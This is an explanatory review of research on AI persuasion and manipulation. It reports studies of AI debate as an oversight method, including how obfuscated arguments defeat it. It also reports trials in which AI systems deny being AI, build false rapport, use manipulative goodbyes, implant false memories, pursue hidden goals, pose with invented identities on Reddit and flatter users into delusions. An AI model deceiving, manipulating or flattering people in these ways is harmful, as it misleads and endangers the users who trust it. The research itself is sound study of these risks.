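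In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, whereas one might fear that a more persuasive deceiver with no opponent would make them less accurate. But software marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, so the judges could trust some of what they read.

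Zachary Kenton and colleagues, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), tested a wider range of tasks. AI judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They were also clearly more accurate with a debate than with no help when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information, as in mathematics problems. The models they tested are now well behind the best, but the difference between the two kinds of task makes sense, because a debater can settle a question about a story by quoting it, while a judge who can't solve an equation may not be able to follow a dispute about it.

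Debate doesn't always help human judges. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people to answer hard reading questions under time pressure. Showing them short arguments for and against each answer didn't help, even with a round of rebuttals. In a 2025 paper, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 about 10% more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after advice from one. The gain varied with the judges' prior beliefs, from 5% for sceptics to 15% for people with mainstream views.

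Debate also requires the two sides to compete, because two AIs that shared an interest in hiding something could both keep quiet about it. It can also fail when the debaters are much more capable than the judge. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) rated models on the Elo scale used in chess and estimated that oversight by debate would succeed 52% of the time against an AI 400 points stronger than its overseer, and less often against stronger ones.

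### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The ledger example works because the honest AI always knows which half is wrong. In 2020, after watching people debate physics problems, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could build a long argument in which some step had to be wrong, but the honest debater couldn't tell which. They called this an obfuscated argument.

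A dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. To support his claim, he divides all the possible smaller factors into a million blocks and claims, for each block, that no number in it divides the 600-digit number. Exactly one of these million claims is false. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method could find them in a reasonable time. If she picks a block at random, she has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing him. Questioning him won't help, because he doesn't know which claim is false either.

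In this case the honest debater could show the judge her quick test. In many disputes she would have nothing so simple, because she knows from long experience, or from a calculation the judge can't follow, that the conclusion is wrong. She can then only say there must be a mistake somewhere. Neither accepting nor rejecting that reply favours the truth, since a judge who accepts it will also reject long, sound arguments when a dishonest debater says the same about them, and a judge who rejects it will believe every obfuscated argument.

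Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a way around this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its case into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each claim a probability, not find the false one. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until it reaches something the judge can check.

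Suppose a dishonest prover offers a chain of 100 steps, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each step a 99% probability of being true. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the prover hasn't established the conclusion, even though the estimator hasn't found the false step. The prover can't gain by disputing the estimates, because 99 of the 100 steps are true and 99% is right on average.

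The same move can also block an honest prover. Even if all 100 steps are true, an estimator can put each at 99% and bring the total down to 37%. The prover would have to convince the judge that one of those figures should be 100%, a difference too small to show reliably. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that true claims have stable arguments, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A chain of ten steps isn't stable, because if each step is 90% likely, the whole chain holds only 35% of the time. An argument from ten independent pieces of evidence, any six of which would be enough, is much more stable, because at 90% each the conclusion holds 99.8% of the time.

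Under that assumption, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one. The proof also assumes that training brings both AIs close to their best strategies and that the judge decides the smallest claims correctly. Nobody knows how many important truths have stable arguments. Many mathematical proofs are long chains in which one bad step invalidates the whole proof, although a computer can check them if someone writes them out formally. Arguments about history or medicine more often rest on several separate lines of evidence.

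### Feedback from the world

A listener who has no opponent to point out a source's errors may still learn how reliable the source is. Quiz takers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues knew some of the answers, so they could judge their partner. Over the ten questions, they became about 14 points less willing to follow Claude to a wrong answer, with no clear change in their willingness to follow it to a right one. People who had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice 60% of the time afterwards, compared with 73% before any such experience. Those people may have been harder to persuade anyway, but the same comparison with human partners showed no drop.

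How quickly feedback works depends on how much people can check. Suppose 30% of a source's claims are false. After 20 claims, a listener who checks one in ten has a 46% chance of catching at least one falsehood, and a listener who checks half has a 96% chance. But if only 6% of the claims are false, as when GPT-4o had to be accurate, even the listener who checks half would miss every falsehood more than half the time. Checking single claims also wouldn't reveal what the source had left out, so she needs to hear from an opponent who knows the omitted facts to guard against misleading selection.

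Feedback can even help a patient deceiver, such as the politician's AI adviser with its long record of being right. So the checks must cover the kind of claim that matters, and people can sometimes arrange this. Alexander, a psychiatrist, describes therapists who have a patient predict what her boyfriend will say if she asks whether he hates her, and then have her ask him. He also describes how Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting false beliefs could strengthen them, while Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found no such effect. The four then designed a larger study together and found that corrections mostly don't backfire.

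The woman whose brother wants her to stop her heart medicine has some of these protections. Her cardiologist can argue the other side, and she can look up the trial her brother shows her. But she can't safely wait to see who was right, because she might find out by having a heart attack.

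## Trials of AI systems that deceive or apply emotional pressure

The chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories lied about facts. An AI can also lie about what it is, befriend someone before asking for anything, or exploit their feelings. Only a few trials have tested these methods on people, and hardly any compared them with honest persuasion.

### A week of friendship before a request

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends a stranger by text for weeks or months, then talks them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues simulated the friendship stage to test whether an AI could build trust as well as a person. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) is based on their trial.

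The 22 volunteers thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each of them texted two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person and the other was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to deny being an AI. Both partners followed an agenda based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the friendship platonic. The AI's software added typos, split long replies into short messages, waited a few minutes before answering and sometimes wrote first after a silence. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

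The AI got 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) to install its app, while the human partners got 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported significantly more trust in the AI than in the human partners and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

A difference of six people is weak evidence. Luck alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four people who complied with the human also complied with the AI, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The requests also differed: the AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app. The human partners came from the lead researcher's university and were not scammers. They had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their regular work.

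The AI's advantage seems to have come from rapport and persistence, helped by a lie about its identity. Volunteers called it a good listener, and one described its company as "almost addictive". Another asked the AI's persona whether he was using AI to write his replies, and believed his answer that he was typing between work projects. Gressel and colleagues also gave the same persona to three companies' models and asked each, in several ways, whether it was an AI. None of the 300 attempts produced an admission.

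The trial can't show whether deception works better than honesty, because no volunteer talked to an AI that admitted being an AI, or to a partner who simply explained why the app was useful. An attentive listener might do just as well without lying. Installing a harmless app because a friend suggests it isn't a mistake in reasoning, although here the "friend" was an AI.

### Replies to a goodbye

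Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) recorded how six of these apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model playing the user chatted briefly and then said it was leaving. Five of the apps responded with emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

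De Freitas and colleagues then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and got one of six replies. They could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Begging the person to stay because the chatbot needs them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
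| Surprise that the person is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the person hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the person's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Saying there is "one more thing" to tell them | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The begging reply, the plainest attempt to cause guilt, had the smallest effect. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt or enjoyment explained why people stayed. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, often politely, so people still trying to leave accounted for much of the extra time.

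In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so the tactic doesn't seem to need much rapport.

These experiments compared manipulation with a neutral goodbye and did not test an honest reason to stay. A reminder such as "Before you go, you asked me to remind you about the dentist" could keep people just as long. If a chatbot has something useful to add, saying so isn't manipulation. The effects were also small in practical terms, since even the strongest reply kept people for less than a minute and a half on average.

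In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and said how they would react. The begging and arm-grabbing replies made them much more inclined to quit the app. The reply promising one more thing did not, even though people rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tested replies for how long they kept users could therefore end up with a manipulative one that few users would object to.

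### False memories after an interview

Shaw and Porter's interviewer took three sessions to persuade students that they had committed invented crimes, but a chatbot can distort memories of a recent event much faster. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) compared ways of questioning witnesses in sessions of 10 to 20 minutes and counted how many of five possible false memories each witness formed.

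People in the control group formed 10.8% of the false memories tested. A misleading survey raised this to 21.6%, and a chatbot with scripted replies had no greater effect than the survey. A chatbot that wrote its own replies raised it to 36.4% and also left people more confident in their false memories.

Psychologists have long known that people given misleading information after an event can later remember it as part of what they saw. The survey shows the effect of false information alone. The chatbot that wrote its own replies had a larger effect, which suggests that responding to what a witness says makes false information more convincing. No group had an interviewer who corrected real mistakes, so the study can't show whether a chatbot implants false details more easily than true ones. The witnesses also had little reason to resist, because they faced no consequences for getting a detail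 wrong.

### Manipulative and plain instructions

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In the manipulative version, the researchers told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. In the plain version, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up.

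An automated judge found manipulative tactics in 30% of the manipulative version's replies about public policy and in 9% of the plain version's. The table shows how many people changed their views. "More convinced" means that someone who was neutral or leaned towards the AI's side moved at least halfway from their starting point to full agreement.

| Outcome | Cards | Plain AI | Manipulative AI |
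|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: more convinced | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment: more convinced | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements: more convinced | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Supplements: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Akbulut and colleagues also measured two actions for each subject, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. The manipulative version did better on all 12 measures, typically by about 2 percentage points, but only three differences were statistically significant. Two of those were about supplements, where the plain version did no better than the cards. On that subject, people also found the plain version less knowledgeable and less engaging than the manipulative one, perhaps because Gemini's safety training makes it cautious about health. So the manipulative instructions may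 have helped partly by making the chatbot more engaging.

People were less likely to change their beliefs when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it attacked another group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the AI may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting.

The plain version wasn't fully honest, since it hid its goal and sometimes used the same tactics, so the study compares more manipulation with less. The smaller trial by Sabour and colleagues had a similar result. There is stronger evidence that lying helps an AI persuade, since GPT-4o was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it had to stick to the truth. A persuader with a weak case may gain more from inventing evidence than from applying emotional pressure.

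### Simulated targets

Some tests of manipulation use AI models in place of people. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), one language model plays a dishonest seller in an online marketplace who asks for payment in advance, and another plays the buyer. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how far one model could shift another's opinions and reported that additional training reduced the shift by up to 62%.

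Tests with simulated listeners can show whether a model will run a scam and which tactics it chooses, but they are a poor guide to how many people would fall for it, because language models make unrealistic listeners. Simulated listeners can also change the persuader's behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' simulated conversations, the manipulative version used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its replies, about twice its rate with real people. The plain version used them in 22% of its replies in the simulations. The researchers think the simulated participants behaved differently from real ones.

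### Warnings

If manipulation works partly because people don't expect it, a warning should weaken it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short warning that chatbots can sound confident when wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then discussed politics with an AI trying to change their minds.

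People who saw no warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The warning cut that shift by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The 8.4 points may include some drift that the AI didn't cause, because every group had a persuasive conversation, but the comparison between warned and unwarned people is sound. Telling people which side the AI would argue for gave no detectable extra protection. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally.

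The AI used emotional appeals instead of facts with half the people in the first experiment. The warning's effect didn't differ significantly between these strategies or between topics, though small differences would have been hard to detect.

Orchinik and Rand chose political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so their results can't show whether a warning helps people tell good arguments from bad ones or just makes them harder to persuade of anything. A warning that AI may be one-sided also doesn't help someone who thinks they are texting a person.

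More specific warnings may work better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI with a harmful hidden goal for advice. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics as they appeared, explained them and pointed out what the AI might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal than those of people without the labels. They also judged the AI's advice more biased and less usable.

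In a pilot study, an early version of the AI was so blatant that people noticed the manipulation without much help from the labels, so Smith and colleagues made the AI subtler. They also knew it had a hidden goal because they had given it one. A tool for everyday conversations would have to work out whether the AI had a hidden goal, and mistaken warnings could put people off good advice.

Noticing manipulation can help people resist it. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research on farewells, reports that people were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity when they thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them.

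Friendly manipulation is hard to detect automatically. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 computer-written romance-baiting conversations, each covering a week, through safety filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters flagged at most 19% of them, and every flagged message was innocent, such as a joke that one filter classified as harassment. But one filter caught nearly all of a set of tax scams, which use threats and urgent demands. The first weeks of romance baiting consist almost entirely of kind messages, so checking one message at a time does not reveal the scam.

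### How ethics rules limit the trials

Researchers can't ethically use the strongest forms of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues write that causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so they invented the funds, supplements and charities and told the participants the truth afterwards. They also note that they could make the AI behave more aggressively towards simulated people than towards real ones.

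Gressel and colleagues stopped their trial after a week to limit emotional attachment, whereas real scammers have months. They banned romance, calls and links, watched the messages for signs of distress, and asked participants to install an app instead of sending money. Insiders the researchers interviewed said that scammers look for lonely, trusting people with savings and drop everyone else early. The trial screened out volunteers in severe distress, some of whom a scammer might have preferred.

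No ethics board would let an AI keep someone awake for two nights, cut them off from their family or threaten them. The trials may therefore greatly understate what an AI could do to a vulnerable person over a long time.

Some of the same rules can also make manipulation look more effective than it would be outside a study. It is much easier to get someone to install a free app than to send their savings to a stranger. People may also be less careful in a study because they assume researchers will protect them. The volunteers in the scam trial had agreed to chat every day, whereas most people who get a text from a stranger can ignore it. The 46% is therefore not an estimate of how many people would lose money.

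Small trials can also miss rare but serious effects. If a method ruined one person in a hundred, a trial with 22 people would have only a 20% chance of including anyone it would ruin. A much larger trial would include some of them, but its average could hide their losses. Evidence of such effects has to come mainly from outside the laboratory, such as from reports of delusions linked to chatbots. Researchers can avoid the usual limits by not asking for consent, as in a covert experiment on Reddit, but this creates ethical problems.

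## What has been observed outside the laboratory

In the past two years, doctors and journalists have described people whose delusions began or grew during long conversations with chatbots. Over the same period, people who looked for signs that AI persuasion was swaying elections or public opinion found almost none. Both can be right, because a chatbot could seriously harm a few people without noticeably changing what the average person believes.

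### Delusions linked to chatbots

A delusion is a false belief that someone keeps regardless of the evidence. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases that seem connected to chatbots, not a medical diagnosis.

The larger of two hospital studies comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that clinicians there saw a rise in patients with AI-related delusions and searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients for words related to AI. They then read the notes of patients diagnosed with psychosis. Lee (2026), in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean account of the study, reports that the clinicians judged a chatbot to have worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or about 1 in 7,700. In 18 of the 28, the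 chatbot had amplified distorted ideas that the patient already had. Only three had no symptoms until a chatbot seemed to set them off.

Seventeen of the 28 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of 17 patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, suggests that people in a first episode may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs. Another possible explanation is that doctors question new patients more closely about their habits.

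A Danish study found a similar rate. Two researchers read 181 medical notes about 126 patients that mentioned chatbots. PsyPost reports that they identified 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) puts the total number of patients at 54,000, so the 11 are about 1 in 4,900. Aarhus University's *New research* adds that such notes became clearly more common over time.

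Both figures are probably too low, since a doctor records chatbot use only if somebody mentions it. They are also shares of psychiatric patients, so they don't give the risk to an ordinary user. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But people who are ill for other reasons use ChatGPT too, so that isn't a count of people it has harmed. The Human Line Project had collected reports of almost 300 such cases by early 2026. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites that number and reports that serious cases have been linked to at least 14 deaths.

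#### Cause and effect

Case reports show how hard it is to tell what a chatbot contributed to a patient's symptoms. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a British hospital with hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also had a low fever, a week of cold symptoms and total insomnia, and either illness or lack of sleep can cause confusion on its own.

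In another case, the illness came before the heavy chatbot use. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who thought online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. After six weeks of medication he had improved little, and he had begun to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot, which may have kept his delusions going.

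Larger collections of cases don't solve this problem. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists 35 "cases", but one of them is an expert commentary and another is a literature review. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that the evidence can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Someone who is becoming ill may withdraw from friends, stop sleeping and turn to a chatbot because it always answers. The conversations would then come before the breakdown even if they did nothing to cause it.

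The most plausible mechanism is a feedback loop. A user raises a strange idea, the chatbot agrees, and the user becomes more certain and raises a stranger one. In chat logs from people who had come to harm, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots encouraged users' grandiose views of themselves, that the language was often affectionate, and that many exchanges involved the false idea that the AI was sentient. Conversations that turned to the relationship between user and chatbot became extremely long.

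*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chats, found that the potential for distorted beliefs came less from invented facts than from chatbots validating what users already believed. These beliefs were most often about what other people think or feel, and users commonly sought the validation and built on it. However, an encouraging reply isn't evidence that the user became more deluded than they would have after a different reply. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't dispel it.

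Making chatbots truthful might help only partly. In the mathematical model in *Sycophantic Chatbots*, a chatbot that tells users what they want to hear can lead even an ideal reasoner into a delusional spiral. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still select the facts that fit a user's suspicion.

In most of these cases, nobody was trying to persuade anyone. The user supplied the idea and the chatbot strengthened it, so the cases are weak evidence that an AI could lead a person to a belief the AI had chosen. However, an AI with an aim could look for people who already half believe the idea it is promoting.

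### How a severe effect can leave the average unchanged

Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and 200 of them (1 in 5,000) become convinced of something delusional. Their belief in it rises from 10 to 90 on a scale from 0 to 100, while everyone else's stays the same. The average across all users rises by 0.016 points (200 × 80 / 1,000,000).

No ordinary trial could detect that. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 38 million people in each group to find the difference reliably. In a trial where 3,000 people used the chatbot, there would be a 55% chance that none of them was susceptible. Yet at the same rate, 200,000 out of a billion users would become deluded.

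An average change of 0.016 points could come from a chatbot that nudged every user by that amount and harmed nobody, or from one that caused large, harmful changes in a few users. To tell which happened, researchers have to count extreme changes and follow up individual cases, much as drug regulators do for side effects too rare to appear in a drug's trials.

### The search for mass effects

An election is a better place to look for a small effect on many people. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that AI had changed votes in the November 2026 US midterms. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. If those advertisements had won many late votes, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

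This rules out a very large effect but not a modest one. Many things affect an election, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point gain for the other side. In addition, AI was used here to make advertisements, whereas in the trials it had its strongest effect in conversation.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes political campaigns using chatbots that text with voters, work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. One candidate who used them was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

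Tadepalli also looked at foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But that report dates from 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models. Tadepalli's last example is a set of several hundred fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, and he is probably right, but nobody measured it.

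His explanation is that trials are "easy-mode persuasion". Participants have signed up to listen, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as a trusted source. A canvasser first has to get people to listen.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an assessment for the research organisation Forethought, counts deception, building relationships, capturing attention and inventing new ideologies as persuasion, along with argument. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that AI in September 2026 was more persuasive than the median person but less persuasive than the median professional. The trials suggest a higher rating, but Linch considers them contrived and gives more weight to how little influence AI seems to have had in the world.

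That is a reasonable judgement about persuasion as a whole, since persuading people includes getting them to listen. It applies less to what happens once someone is listening. An AI could be excellent at changing minds in conversation and still have little influence because few people talk to it.

Simon takes roughly this view. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and considers getting people's attention much harder, and shifting a view they already hold harder still. AI makes the conversation itself almost free, but a campaign still has to pay to find people willing to talk. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 with traditional methods.

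At the response rate that Tadepalli reports, a campaign that texts 10,000 voters would get 170 replies. Even if the chatbot moved every one of those who replied by 10 points, about as much as in the large British trials, the average voter on the list would move by only 0.17 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of such an effect remained after a month, which would leave 0.07 points. If the other side's chatbot reached as many people, most of that would cancel out. So the trial results could be entirely correct, and the campaign's effect could still be too small for a pollster to notice.

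People may be even less willing to talk than those replies suggest. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, mentions that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI.

None of this covers fraud, which can be profitable even when almost nobody falls for it. Crime statistics may miss much of AI's role in fraud, because people can report the use of AI only if they notice it, and the victim of a text-message scam usually can't tell whether AI wrote the messages.

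### A covert experiment on Reddit

One experiment did find a large effect outside the laboratory, among people who had asked for an argument. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts there.

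According to the unpublished abstract *Can AI Change Your View?*, language models wrote 16 draft replies to each post, and another model chose the best through a knockout tournament. The software then waited between 10 minutes and three hours before posting the winner. It assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply, which the table compares with ordinary human replies.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
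|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised, using traits inferred from the poster's history | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Written by a model trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation made no clear difference, as in the British trials. The personalised replies did better than about 98% of the forum's experts (active members who had earned at least 30 deltas). During the experiment, no member raised a concern that an AI might have written the comments.

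The comparison with humans is less secure than the comparison among the three kinds of reply, because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to human or AI repliers. They also skipped posts that needed recent knowledge. More seriously, they dropped posts that were later deleted, leaving only 478 of 1,061. If none of the deleted posts would have earned the AI a delta, a rate of 17% would fall to about 8%. That is still well above the human rate, even without a similar reduction to the human rate.

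Persuading a poster to award a delta is also easier than persuading someone to vote a certain way or transfer money. The poster has invited disagreement, can award a delta for a single good point, and doesn't have to still agree a week later.

#### What the accounts wrote

According to the abstract, a researcher reviewed every comment to make sure nothing harmful or unethical was posted. After the experiment became public, Reddit let the forum's moderators release the comments, and *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them. In 43%, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession, a nationality or a history of trauma. Linch lists some of the personas, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

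Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources such as research or laws, and 65% to personal experience, which the AI didn't have. 44% used a vivid case to suggest that something is common. A language model labelled the comments. Two people checked its labels for mental shortcuts like this one and agreed with about 95% of them, but the examples they checked had also helped to refine the model's instructions, so its accuracy on the other comments is probably lower.

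The comments therefore mixed evidence, deception and manipulation. The released archive doesn't show which model or type of reply produced each comment, and Jaidka and Ahmed didn't test which tactics earned deltas. An invented trauma counsellor may have convinced people because of the false credentials, or the same argument might have worked just as well without them.

#### What an unpublished study can support

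The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators made it public in April. Reddit's chief legal officer called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and Reddit banned the accounts. The paper never appeared in a journal. The abstract describes the experiment as still running, so its figures are interim. Outsiders can't check how the researchers chose or analysed their data.

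The exact rates therefore deserve little weight, but some of the evidence doesn't depend on the abstract. The comments exist, and Jaidka and Ahmed cite public totals of 6 to 12 deltas per account. If that held for all 33 accounts in their archive, the 1,532 comments earned roughly 200 to 400 deltas, a rate of 13% to 26%, close to the abstract's figures. It seems safe to conclude that AI accounts changed some people's stated opinions on a real forum and went unnoticed for months. The experiment can't show whether they would also change the opinions of people who hadn't asked to be challenged.

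### Reasons a large effect could go unseen

The Reddit accounts suggest that successful influence would be hard to see, which is one reply to the sceptics. Researchers may catch only the clumsy fake accounts. A chatbot that millions of people already use for other things could also slip its views into ordinary conversations, where it would already have their attention.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion by chatbots with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them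 by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

This is the best evidence that the gap between trials and real-world use comes from people choosing what to talk about. If the three groups were about equal in size, the true hidden effect could be anywhere from zero to roughly 0.12, and even the upper end is only a third of the open effect. But a chatbot that waits for an economic policy to come up may not get many chances to argue. One that raised the subject, or worked on beliefs people discuss with it every day, such as what their partner thinks of them, might have more effect. A small average effect also doesn't rule out a large effect on a few users.

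A second reply is that AI persuasion is too new to have had much visible effect. The study in which AI beat champion debaters came out only in June 2026, and campaigns were still experimenting with chatbots that autumn. This is a good reason not to treat one election as a forecast. But it is no reason to expect people to become more willing to answer a stranger's text, and campaigns that improve their chatbots will face opponents who have improved theirs.

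The third reply is that AI companies stop their models from being used this way. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, but other leading models complied. A determined campaign or government could also use an open model that no company controls. Restrictions may have reduced the amount of AI propaganda, but they don't explain why the propaganda that exists gets so little response.

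The restrictions also haven't stopped chatbots from encouraging delusions. *DelusionEval* (2026) took transcripts from 18 people who had been through delusional spirals, turned them into 677 conversation histories and tested how newer chatbots would continue them. The newer chatbots still showed behaviours characteristic of the spirals. A rule against political propaganda doesn't cover this, because the chatbot is only agreeing with its user.
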